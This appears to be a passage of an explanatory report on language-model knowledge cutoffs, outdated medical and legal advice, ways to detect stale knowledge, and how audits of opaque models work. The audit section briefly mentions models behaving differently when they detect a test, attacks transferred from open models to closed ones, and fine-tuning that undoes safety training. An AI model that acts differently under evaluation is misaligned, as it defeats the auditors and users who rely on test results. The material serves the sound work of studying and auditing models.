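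The September 2023 date is less certain than it looks, because gpt-oss-120b answered many questions badly even before the break. Its average fell from 0.72 to 0.19, a smaller drop than Grok-4's. It may have been trained on some data from 2024 that it mostly can't recall. It is more worrying for a user that its refusals rose only from 6% to 32%, so the model still attempted about two thirds of the questions about events after the break, mostly without success.

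The choice of questions also limits how useful the test is to a hospital. Just over half of them come from two British news outlets, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mail*. A model that correctly answers questions about celebrity deaths up to November 2024 may still give dosing rules that were out of date by then. Some questions, such as which of two players won a tennis match, can also be answered correctly by chance, although a few lucky answers won't hide a sharp drop in accuracy.

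### The same model on another subject

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's knowledge depends on the subject. The researchers tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy between 1999 and 2026: monthly figures such as inflation, share prices, and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. Many of these figures barely change from month to month, so a model could often be right by repeating the previous month's value. To measure knowledge, the researchers left out the numerical questions that can be answered this way and gave interest-rate rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight. Each question has three or four possible answers, and guessing scores about 27% under this method.

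They placed a model's effective cutoff at the last quarter in which its accuracy was above the midpoint between chance and its 2015–2020 level. For GPT-5, that was the third quarter of 2024, which agrees with OpenAI's reported date of September 2024. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before the December 2023 cutoff that Meta reports. On news events, as the table shows, the same model remained accurate until September 2023, more than two years later than on economic data. The exact quarter depends on where researchers set the threshold, but even with a looser one, the model's financial knowledge ended well before its answers stopped indicating that it had such knowledge.

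### Why asking the model doesn't work

A model has no record of its own training. Its answer to a question about its cutoff comes from patterns in its training text, a date the developer trained it to give, or instructions the company running it adds to each conversation. The training text can hardly contain a reliable account of when its own collection stopped, but it contains plenty of writing about earlier models. The date that gpt-oss-120b gave, September 2021, was the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, so the newer model may have been repeating a date common in text about the older one. Pęzik and colleagues got two different dates from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one in 2021 and one in 2023, although Google gave its cutoff as June 2024.

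Even if a model states its cutoff consistently, it may only have been trained to give that answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave October 2023 as its cutoff and denied knowing about any event from November onwards, but warns that a model's knowledge can run a few months past the stated date. Refusals can also start too early. *TiEBe* (2025), another test using questions about dated world events, found that the model Sabiá-3 refused unusually many questions even about events before its reported cutoff.

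A model may not reliably report which individual facts it knows. Qian and colleagues tested this by offering each possible answer twice, once labelled as known and once as a guess. GPT-5 chose a "known" option for 38% of all the facts, although it got 76% of the harder, filtered questions right. On the filtered questions where it chose a "guess" option, it was right 61% of the time. When the researchers told it to answer as if it were an earlier date, the share of answers it labelled as known fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

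Smaller models made the opposite error and overstated their knowledge. Two Qwen models labelled about 70% of their answers as known and got 36% to 37% right. Llama-3.3-70B kept labelling answers as known for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance.

Whether an error in the reported cutoff matters depends on how the model is used. Qian and colleagues wrote for investors who test a model's forecasts on past data and need to be sure that its training data doesn't include the outcome. For them, a reported cutoff later than the effective one is cautious, because the training data probably includes nothing after it. But if a hospital's managers count on knowledge up to the reported date, the same gap of ten quarters means that the model is missing two and a half years of changes that they think it has learned. The release date, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*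 recommends as a safe upper limit on a model's knowledge, doesn't help the hospital, which needs a lower limit.

Both users can estimate how current the model's knowledge is by testing it on dated facts from their own field, as Qian and colleagues recommend. The hospital's pharmacists could list antibiotic guidelines that changed in known months over the past five years, ask the model about the points that changed, and see how recent a revision has to be before the model starts giving the old rule. The test doesn't require access to the weights, but it does require enough revisions to distinguish a real drop in accuracy from chance errors, and a narrow specialty may not have had that many.

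### Adding up the months

Even if a reported cutoff is accurate, a model's knowledge is already some months old on the day of release. Its knowledge age at retirement therefore has two parts:

age at retirement = (release date − cutoff) + (retirement date − release date)

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a technical listing, gives May 2025 as the model's reliable knowledge cutoff and 24 November 2025 as its release date. Counting from the end of May, its knowledge was about six months old at release. The listing also gives 24 November 2026 as the earliest possible retirement date, when the model's knowledge would be 18 months old. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* now sets retirement for 22 January 2027, after 14 months of service, when that knowledge will be about 20 months old. If customers used the model evenly throughout its service, its knowledge would be 13 months old on average when used.

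Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* allows the same calculation for a newer model. The company's current overview gives the cutoff for that model's successor, Opus 5.5. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Reuters reported the launch of Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

| Model | Reported knowledge cutoff | Release | Age at release | Retirement | Age at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
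| Claude Opus 4.5 | May 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 6 months | 22 January 2027 | 20 months |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 2 months | 24 July 2027 at the earliest | at least 14 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 3 months | 22 September 2027 at the earliest | at least 15 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months | none listed | unknown |

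Anthropic released Opus 5 about two months after its cutoff, compared with six for Opus 4.5. But it plans to offer Opus 5 for at least a year, so the model's knowledge will age at least six times as much in service as it did before release. Releasing models faster shortens the wait before release but not the larger part of this aging, which comes from keeping a tested snapshot in use. OpenAI offers snapshots so that performance stays consistent, but a snapshot's knowledge gets older for as long as it stays in use.

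A model can also stay available after its earliest retirement date. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, and Anthropic had promised to keep it until at least 15 October 2026. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic still listed it as active, with no retirement date set. Its knowledge was then 21 months old, which is older than Opus 4.5's will be when Opus 4.5 retires.

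The result also depends on which reported date one starts from. Anthropic's help page for ordinary users gives only the end of the training data, which for Opus 4.5 is August 2025. Someone who counted from August would put the model's age at retirement at 17 months instead of 20. A newer model also doesn't always have newer knowledge. Claude Fable 5.2 is the successor to Fable 5.1, but Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for both. A customer who switched from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 would have had a new model to test but, according to the reported dates, no later knowledge.

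Companies that offer another developer's models can retire them before the developer does. GitHub (2026) announced that its coding assistant, Copilot, would drop Opus 4.5 on 1 September 2026, when the model's knowledge would be 15 months old. T-Systems' *Scheduled for Retirement*, a notice from a German IT company, gives 30 November 2026 as the last day for Opus 5 on its service, almost eight months before Anthropic's earliest retirement date for the model. A hospital that gets its model through such a company has to check both that company's schedule and the developer's.

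Nobody can set a date when people must stop using a model with downloadable weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them for as long as they like. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, the model's knowledge was already 14 months old counting from OpenAI's own cutoff, or 23 months old counting from the point where Pęzik and colleagues saw its scores fall.

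## What errors does outdated knowledge cause, and can they be detected?

Outdated knowledge makes a model wrong only about what has changed since its training cutoff, and the harm depends on what changed. Doctors once kept the blood sugar of critically ill patients within a tight range because early evidence suggested that it helped. The NICE-SUGAR trial then found that more patients died under this regime than under conventional treatment. A model that still recommended tight control could contribute to a death, but one that missed a change from "may consider" to "should recommend" in a guideline would harm few patients. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) mention both kinds of change in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, and argue that models need to unlearn old standards as well as learn new ones.

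The formula for the hypothetical hospital's antibiotic checker used an invented value of 0.10 for *b*, the model's accuracy on questions whose answers had changed. Medicine is a good field for finding realistic values because professional societies publish dated guidelines that researchers can compare.

### One guideline, two dates

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, compared the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. The researchers extracted the recommendations that differed and automatically generated 363 multiple-choice questions about them. Five models answered the same questions under identical instructions.

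GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B, which have training cutoffs after June 2023, all scored above 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, with earlier cutoffs, did significantly worse. The paper concludes that newer training data, and not just larger model size, raised the scores, and that hospitals should treat a model's recency as a safety issue.

The comparison can't fully separate recency from ability, because the three models with newer data are also better models. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, has more than five times as many weights as Llama-2-13B. It would help to test all five models on recommendations that stayed the same in both versions. If the older models did just as badly on those, their weakness would have little to do with dates. It would also help to check whether a model's wrong answers match the 2021 advice, which would indicate outdated knowledge, or are random, which would indicate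 low ability.

### Many guidelines over many years

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, recorded which wrong answers models chose. They searched about 23,000 papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, for guidelines that the same organisation had issued on the same topic at different times. Language models extracted the differences between earlier and later versions, checked them, and turned them into 721 questions. The test, TempoMed-Bench, covers changes in guidelines published between 2008 and 2026.

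Each question lists the later guideline's recommendation, the earlier guideline's, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". Guan and colleagues asked every question three times, with the options in a different order each time, because some models favour an option because of its position.

| Model | Current answer | Superseded answer | Other wrong answer | "I don't know" or unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
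| GPT-5 | 70.69% | 15.05% | 2.87% | 11.39% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95% | 7.59% | 1.67% | 45.79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.92% | 25.29% | 14.01% | 5.77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.64% | 23.81% | 16.09% | 0.46% |

When GPT-5 chose a wrong recommendation, it chose the superseded one about five times out of six, compared with the one in three expected from random choice among the three wrong recommendations. The two small models made more mistakes, but only about 60% to 64% of them were superseded recommendations. A stronger model may therefore make fewer errors, but its errors may be harder to catch, because a doctor is more likely to notice a strange recommendation than one she learned as correct five years ago.

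GPT-4o gave superseded answers half as often as GPT-5, but mostly because it answered "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions. When it chose a recommendation, it chose the current one 83% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5. A hospital comparing the two would have to decide how many unanswered questions it could accept.

Guan and colleagues then grouped the answers by the year of the later guideline. All models did worse on newer guidelines, but accuracy fell roughly in a straight line, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in training data because other authors have had less time to cite them. They compared each model with itself, so differences in ability between models can't explain the decline, but newer questions could still be harder for some other reason.

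When given four options, a model can also pick the correct recommendation from a guideline published after its cutoff. Its training data may include the trials that led to the change, or the new recommendation may look the most plausible. Doctors don't usually give a chatbot four answers to choose from, so multiple-choice scores may overstate how well a model would do on the ward.

### How steps can add up to a slope

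The COVID-19 study found a sharp difference between models, while TempoMed-Bench found a gradual decline within each one. This is partly because the COVID-19 study used only two versions of one guideline. A model's cutoff falls either before or after the newer version, so the study could not detect a gradual decline.

How often new advice appears in training data also depends on the subject. Doctors, journalists and health agencies wrote an enormous amount about COVID-19 treatment, so the training data of a model trained after a change would probably include the new advice many times. A revised guideline on a rare disease gets far less attention. The society also issued several versions between August 2021 and June 2023, so some of the advice that was new compared with 2021 may have been in circulation for a year or more by June 2023.

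A gradual decline in average accuracy can consist entirely of sharp drops in individual subjects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model knows ten subjects equally well and that its knowledge of a different subject ends each year from 2015 to 2024. Its accuracy on each subject drops suddenly, but its average accuracy falls a little every year. Effective cutoffs differ between news and economic data, which makes the same pattern plausible in medicine. TempoMed-Bench averages only 38 questions per guideline year, too few to look for a separate drop in every specialty.

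The antibiotic checker's managers cannot simply adopt a value of *b* from either study. The 90% scores on COVID-19 may be too optimistic for pneumonia, and GPT-5's 70.69% combines results for changes from before and after its cutoff. Several newer models have also replaced the ones tested in both studies.

### When the old evidence outnumbers the new

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used systematic reviews, which combine the evidence from all suitable studies on a medical question. The Cochrane Collaboration, an international research organisation, regularly updates its reviews, and in 512 cases the conclusion had changed. For example, a 2011 review concluded that researchers needed better studies to tell whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, the conclusion was that antibiotics may help, but the benefit may be small and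 has to be weighed against the risk of resistant bacteria.

Eight models had to say whether the evidence supported a treatment, refuted it or was insufficient. They gave the outdated verdict in 32.0% to 40.6% of cases, but a model that guessed at random would do so a third of the time. Slightly better evidence of outdated knowledge is that six of the eight models matched the old verdicts better than the new ones, although some of the differences were tiny.

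Most of the newer verdicts came out before 2023, when the models' training data ended, so the cutoff can't explain most of the errors. Vladika and colleagues searched for the reviews in the training data of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish its data, and found that the titles of older reviews appeared more often. Copies of old text had also made models' knowledge of Wikipedia older than their reported cutoffs. But OLMo 2 was one of the two models that agreed better with the newer verdicts, so the number of mentions can't fully explain the errors.

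### Knowing when a recommendation applied

Sometimes the older guideline is the right one to use. A doctor reviewing a patient's treatment from 2018, or a court deciding whether it was negligent, needs to know what the guideline recommended that year. Guan and colleagues therefore also asked the models for the earlier guideline's recommendation, giving its year in the question. Depending on the model, accuracy was only 25% to 54% of its level for the later guideline.

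They also tested whether models could date each change in recommendation. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked whether the model agreed with the older statement and with the newer one, according to the latest guideline at the time. A model that dated the change correctly would switch from the older statement to the newer one in the year of the revision. GPT-5 did so for only 3.64% of the pairs. For 78.18%, its answers varied from year to year without a clear pattern. The percentages suggest a sample of only 55 pairs, and each pair required 54 answers, so a few errors could make a mostly correct history count as a failure. Still, a model whose answers vary between neighbouring years is not a reliable source on what doctors knew at the time.

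MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, looked better than GPT-5 when judged only on consistency, but mainly because it agreed with both statements in every year for more than half of the pairs.

### A search tool can lower accuracy

Guan and colleagues also gave two models search tools to see whether access to medical literature would solve the problem. The tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, are software collections that let a language model search sources such as PubMed, the main index of medical papers.

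| Model | Search tools | Accuracy on the later guideline | Accuracy on the earlier guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | none | 79.7% | 37.73% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.87% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.55% | 43.62% |
| GPT-4.1 | none | 78.1% | 27.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.93% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.20% | 29.56% |

In the retrieval test, ToolUniverse raised GPT-5's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points from a baseline of 79.7%, while Biomni lowered it by 3.15 points. That baseline isn't comparable with GPT-5's 70.69% in the main test, probably because the retrieval test leaves out unusable answers and "I don't know". Recalculating the main result that way gives 79.8%.

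With GPT-4.1 the result was reversed, so neither set of tools was better for both models. Both sets helped both models with the earlier guidelines, but even the best result there was just over half right. Guan and colleagues describe one failure in which the model found the correct guideline but still answered wrongly. A web search had added other documents to the conversation, and they think conflicting information in these misled the model.

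### Asking a model to approve a recommendation

A doctor might instead show the model a recommendation and ask whether it is still correct. Wu and colleagues tested something close to this with ConflictMedQA. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025 and wrote an altered version of each by hand. A typical change raised the threshold for a diagnosis or replaced one drug with another. A language model then wrote 11 patient scenarios for each version, 4,290 in all, and seven models had to endorse or reject the recommendation.

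GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the altered ones, approving the rest even though they contradicted the guideline. It averaged 65% accuracy across both kinds, the best of the seven models, while approving everything would have scored 50%. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the altered recommendations but did worse overall because it endorsed fewer of the correct ones.

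Wu and colleagues call the altered versions "pseudo-outdated" because most were probably never official advice. The test therefore measures how well a model detects subtle mistakes, and less directly whether it retains old guidance. Real superseded advice might be harder for a model to reject, because the model was trained on respectable sources that recommend it.

They tried two remedies on three smaller models: retrieval from a collection of the 195 correct recommendations, and further training that rewarded the model for preferring the correct version to the altered one. Retrieval alone made Llama-3-8B contradict itself more. Among the pairs where it endorsed at least one version, the share where it endorsed both rose from 45% to 70%. Further training alone hardly changed this share, at 43%, but the two remedies together lowered it to 26%. The training used the same recommendations as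 the test, with new patient scenarios, so the improvement may not extend to recommendations outside the collection.

### Repealed law in court

Outdated legal advice has turned up in court filings, usually among other mistakes. Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. One is *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, which a federal court in Colorado decided in November 2025. The entry lists four invented cases, four misrepresented cases and one reliance on a repealed law, all attributed to a lawyer. The court imposed a $3,000 fine and later added $25,000 in costs.

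Two days before that decision, a tribunal in Québec ruled in a dispute between a person without a lawyer and the minister responsible for social assistance. Charlotin records a repealed law in that case too, along with false quotations. Of the 50 decisions the database lists for 4 to 17 November 2025, only these two involve repealed law, while dozens involve invented cases.

Outdated law may be more common in AI-assisted filings than the database shows, because the database only covers cases with invented material and would usually leave out a filing whose sole fault was citing a repealed law. An opponent who looks up an invented case finds nothing, which is immediately suspicious, but one who looks up a repealed law may find a real text with the right number and wording, and has to notice that it is no longer in force.

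The evidence that a training cutoff caused these errors is also weak. In the Colorado case, the use of AI is only inferred, and the lawyer could have copied the repealed law from an old brief. Even if a model supplied it, the law may have been repealed long before the cutoff.

### Confidence is a poor warning

A reader can't tell from the tone of an answer that it is out of date. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026), a later version of the COVID-19 study, warns that people may trust fluent answers too much, especially in stressful situations. A program can check the probabilities the model assigned to each word fragment. If those probabilities are low, the program could send the answer to a person for checking.

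Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, tested whether this catches outdated answers. They used 1,342 facts about who heads a government, coaches a team, chairs an organisation or owns a company. Wikidata, a public database, records when each holder took over and left, so a program could compare the models' answers to 3,511 questions with the full list of past and present holders.

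When Elbadry and colleagues asked Llama-2 who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. They call this "stale recall". For a Croatian club, the model named someone who wasn't on the club's list of coaches, which they call "confabulation". Tuchel had already left Paris by September 2022, when Llama-2's training data end, so a model can give an answer that was out of date even at its own cutoff.

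They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one word fragment and high when it spreads the probability over many. Average entropy was 1.12 for correct answers about unchanged facts, 1.99 for stale answers and 2.93 for invented ones, but the groups overlapped a great deal. One plausible threshold for flagging uncertain answers missed 55% of the stale ones. Almost a third of the stale answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

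Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't help much in detecting outdated answers, because a model that has learned an old fact well keeps repeating it. A model that is inventing a name, by contrast, may give a different one each time.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Elbadry and colleagues got much better results from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers a model produces internally while it answers. If **h** is the list of these numbers at one layer of the network, the probe calculates

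probability that the fact has changed = *σ*(**w** · **h** + *c*)

The probe multiplies each number in **h** by a learned weight from the list **w**, adds the results and a constant *c*, and uses the function *σ* to turn the total into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers trained a probe for each of six models on facts labelled as changed or unchanged since that model's cutoff, then tested each probe on facts excluded from its training.

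The probes scored between 0.83 and 0.95 on AUROC (the AUC used earlier to compare readable and opaque models), where guessing would score 0.5. Methods designed to detect uncertainty or error averaged only 0.49 to 0.57. Elbadry and colleagues explain this geometrically: the list of weights that detects change is nearly at right angles to the lists that detect uncertainty and correctness. When they removed the uncertainty and correctness signals from the internal numbers and retrained the probe, its score hardly changed.

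The gap exists partly because the probe was trained on labeled examples of changed facts and the other methods were not. A different classifier trained on the same examples averaged 0.82, so the labels seem to matter more than this particular probe. The models also got many of the unchanged facts wrong for other reasons. The test penalizes a method for low confidence in those answers, even though a hospital would want them flagged too.

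A probe may identify facts that are likely to have changed since a model's training ended, without detecting the changes themselves. The year in the question is one clue, because a fact can only have changed after the cutoff if the question is about a later date. Elbadry and colleagues therefore limited the main test to questions about years after the cutoff, which lowered the scores by 0.07 on average. A probe could still learn that clubs replace coaches more often than companies change owners. Further experiments suggest that it partly detects competition between several names the model associates with a post.

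To rule out such clues in the questions, they compared models with different cutoffs, asking both the same questions about facts that had changed between the two cutoffs. Llama-2, with a cutoff in September 2022, and Qwen-2.5, with one in June 2024, were compared on 985 such questions. The probe on Llama-2 gave the higher score with a probability of 0.992. Across twelve pairs of models, the probability ranged from 0.975 to 0.998.

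This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on the question alone. But each model has its own probe, trained on labels based on that model's cutoff. Even with the same question, the probes could give different results because Llama-2's has learned to treat 2024 as late and Qwen-2.5's has learned to treat it as early, with little dependence on what either model knows about the particular fact.

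The method is still far from practical use in a hospital. The six models have 2 to 9 billion weights, and nobody knows whether the result holds for the much larger ones that companies sell. Some of the samples are small; Qwen-2.5 produced only 18 stale recalls. Medical opinion may also shift over years, unlike posts and owners, which change on a definite day. The probe also needs access to the model's weights and internal activity, which a hospital doesn't have when it uses a company's model over the internet.

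Even with access, the pharmacists would have to train the probe on guidelines they know have changed. They could check the model's answers about those guidelines directly, so the probe would be useful only if it also flagged changes they had missed. Elbadry and colleagues show that a probe can do this for new clubs and governments, but they did not test whether one trained on football coaches or guideline revisions works for drug doses.

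### When predictions drift

A sepsis alert can also go out of date, but it contains no outdated statement that a probe or a pharmacist could find. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a sepsis alert made by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, because it was producing spurious warnings. The COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's mix of patients, which changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

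An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the model. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in a month, of whom 50 develop sepsis. The alert goes off for 40 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950, so 30% of its 135 warnings are right. The next month, 200 patients with a viral infection replace 200 other patients without sepsis. Many of the new patients have a fever, and the alert goes off for 120 of them. It still catches 40 of the 50 sepsis cases and gives 75 false warnings among the remaining 750 patients. Now 17% of its 235 warnings are right.

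A manager who checked only the share of sepsis cases caught would see 80% in both months. But the nurses would have to respond to 100 more warnings, nearly all false, and might start to ignore the alert. The total number of warnings is a useful sign because the hospital can count it every day, without waiting for diagnoses. A rise in that number doesn't reveal the cause, though, because a real outbreak of sepsis would also increase it.

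Too few alerts are harder to notice than too many. If a new group of patients develops sepsis without the usual fever, the alert goes off less often, and the ward may appear to have fewer sepsis cases. The hospital discovers the missed cases only when it compares the alerts with later diagnoses. Even those diagnoses can mislead, because a doctor who responds to a correct alert with early antibiotics may prevent the illness, which makes the alert look like a false alarm.

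## What can an audit of an opaque model establish?

The University of Michigan's hospital could tell from the number of warnings that something was wrong with its sepsis alert, without looking inside the model. How much more an outsider can learn depends on what the hospital and the alert's maker are willing to show. An audit is a structured examination of a model or its use against stated claims or standards, by someone other than the team that built it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by the access the auditor gets. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and internal activity, and lets the auditor train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probability of each word fragment. Outside-the-box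 access means documents, data and records about how people built the model and how they use it, and an auditor can have it with or without the weights.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a reviewer gives the hospital's antibiotic checker *n* orders, each containing a dangerous overdose, and it flags them all. If the checker really misses a share *p* of overdoses, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The reviewer can rule out values of *p* so high that a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the 95% upper bound:

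(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30, when some were claiming series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. After 100 operations without a death, a surgeon can conclude only that the risk of death is probably below 3%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 tests without a failure, or exactly 2,995 according to Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

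The hospital's pharmacists tested 500 past orders, but only orders that contain an overdose can show whether the checker misses overdoses, and most past orders don't contain one. If only 20 of the 500 did, *n* is 20, and the bound is much higher than the 0.6% that 500 would give. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tested an automated evaluation method, had the same count of no failures in 20 and calculated an exact upper limit of 13.9%, so the checker could be missing one overdose in eight.

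Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, also calculated that a model that fails once in 1,000 times has a 59.4% chance of getting through 520 tests without a failure, while one that fails once in 100 times has a 0.5% chance. A few hundred clean tests are therefore good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. Auditors can show that a model is capable of a failure by finding one instance they can reproduce, but they can't rule that failure out, however many clean tests they run.

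The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If a reviewer writes 120 orders and makes 25 versions of each, the 3,000 tests are not independent, because a model that handles one version of an order correctly will probably handle the others correctly too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each order and *ρ* measures how closely their results agree. With *m* = 25 and *ρ* = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation and recommends that testers also report a bound from a model of the dependence.

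Language models can also give different answers to the same question. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how consistently Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests. One answer per request agreed with the majority of 20 answers only 92.5% of the time, and three answers raised this to 95.1%. Repeating a question improves the estimate for that question but doesn't test the model on new ones. Kaur points to Anthropic's document on Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The company had collected five responses to each prompt, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses from the published figures, even though users receive individual responses.

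A bound covers only cases like the ones sampled. If the pharmacists tested only orders for adults, their result puts no limit on errors in orders for children. Public test sets can differ from real use. Kaur compared the wording of two widely used collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The real messages were ordinary, though, and the collections may resemble actual attacks more closely. The bound also holds only for the date of the test, as the hospital learned when the pneumonia guideline changed in September. Finally, it assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in testing, but some models may behave differently when they detect a test.

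### Comparing groups and changing one input

An auditor who suspects discrimination can compare error rates between groups, but detecting a difference between low error rates takes a lot of data. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each of two models to have an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%. The same calculation applies to two groups of patients, and if the error rates are 20% and 10%, about 155 patients in each group are enough. An auditor can find a large difference in loan refusals fairly easily, but a hospital may not treat enough members of a small minority in ten years to show that a rare, dangerous error affects them twice as often.

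A reviewer can also send the same case twice with one detail changed. Adding kidney failure to an order should make the checker reconsider the dose, but changing the surname should make no difference. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (2026), a test of language models on Chinese environmental law enforcement, applies this method to legal rules. The model receives a case with the relevant provision and decides on a penalty. It then receives the same case with an altered provision, such as a different range of fines, and should change its conclusion to match. Since the first exchange stays in the conversation, a failure could mean that the model did not use the new text or that it stuck to its earlier answer.

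These paired tests are a direct way to check whether one detail matters, but the auditor has to think of that detail. They can also mislead. Removing an applicant's ethnicity may change nothing because her postcode conveys much of the same information. Changing only a pregnant patient's recorded sex to male creates a case that gives little evidence of how the model treats real patients. Casper and colleagues warn that many methods of this kind do not reliably identify which inputs caused an output.

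### Looking inside the model

White-box access lets an auditor use a probe, the kind of classifier that Elbadry and colleagues trained to recognise outdated facts. Casper and colleagues suggest using one to test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. If an auditor with only query access finds no pandering, that result covers only the conversations they tried. With internal access, the auditor can try to predict from the model's internal numbers whether the user has revealed that they are conservative or liberal. If good enough classifiers all fail, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics, even in conversations nobody tried. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model panders, because a model may carry information that it never uses.

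Access to the weights also makes it easier to search for failures. An auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a wrong output, instead of trying changes at random. This can find strange inputs that no person would think of. People without access to a model's weights can sometimes develop attacks on open models and then use them on the closed one. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

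In a fine-tuning test, the auditor trains the model a little further to see what it can be made to do. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost completely undid a model's training to withhold dangerous knowledge. The test is informative about models whose weights anyone can download or that customers can train further, but it doesn't measure how an unmodified model will behave on a hospital ward.

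Casper and colleagues say that a finite number of queries can't guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. They hope that thoroughly understanding a model's calculations could provide evidence that certain failures are absent. When they wrote, researchers had attempted such a thorough understanding only for simple tasks, so white-box access added evidence but still gave no guarantee.

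### Documents and records

Auditors can learn things from documents that they can't learn from queries or weights. Auditors who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. They could also check whether the training data included a developer's test questions, in which case a high score might reflect memorization. To investigate outdated medical advice, an auditor could count how often the old and new versions of a guideline appear in the data, as Vladika and colleagues did with systematic reviews in OLMo 2's open data.

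An auditor who has a developer's internal test results can check them or focus on what the developer didn't test. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes how outsiders repeat a developer's tests, usually those whose results were surprising or close to a safety threshold. They sometimes find mistakes in the original testing, or find that a small change in wording changes the result. To repeat a test properly, they need nearly the same version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum admits are often hard to get. Outsiders can also review a test's design without rerunning it, for instance by asking whether a biology quiz measures the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge, but this won't reveal errors the developer made while running the test.

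The Forum says that outside assessments complement a company's own safety work but can't replace it. That is reasonable, since a company's staff know its systems best, but the Forum's members are also the companies that decide how much outsiders may see.

Deployment records come from the hospital or bank that uses the model. They show which version ran, what cases it received and what staff did with its outputs. Without them, an auditor can't check the 3/*n* bound's assumption that the tested cases resemble the real ones. Records of individual decisions can also help people contest those decisions.

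### Do auditors need more than queries?

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why queries alone are insufficient for an audit. The auditor can't test every possible input, so has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately, such as a model and the filter in front of it. A system can pass simple tests for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, particularly if its developer knew about the tests and adjusted the outputs. Explanations based only on outputs are often unreliable. Finally, a list of failures does little to help developers fix them.

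Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms without looking inside them, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) on her blog, mathbabe. She says she doesn't need to guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get and sees how a system treated actual people. She accepts most of the other limits but doesn't think they are an auditor's problem. In her view, an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, for example whether a system treats black patients badly. Finding out why is a job for the people who repair the system, and an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to look only for problems worth repairing. O'Neil doesn't mind how the system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests.

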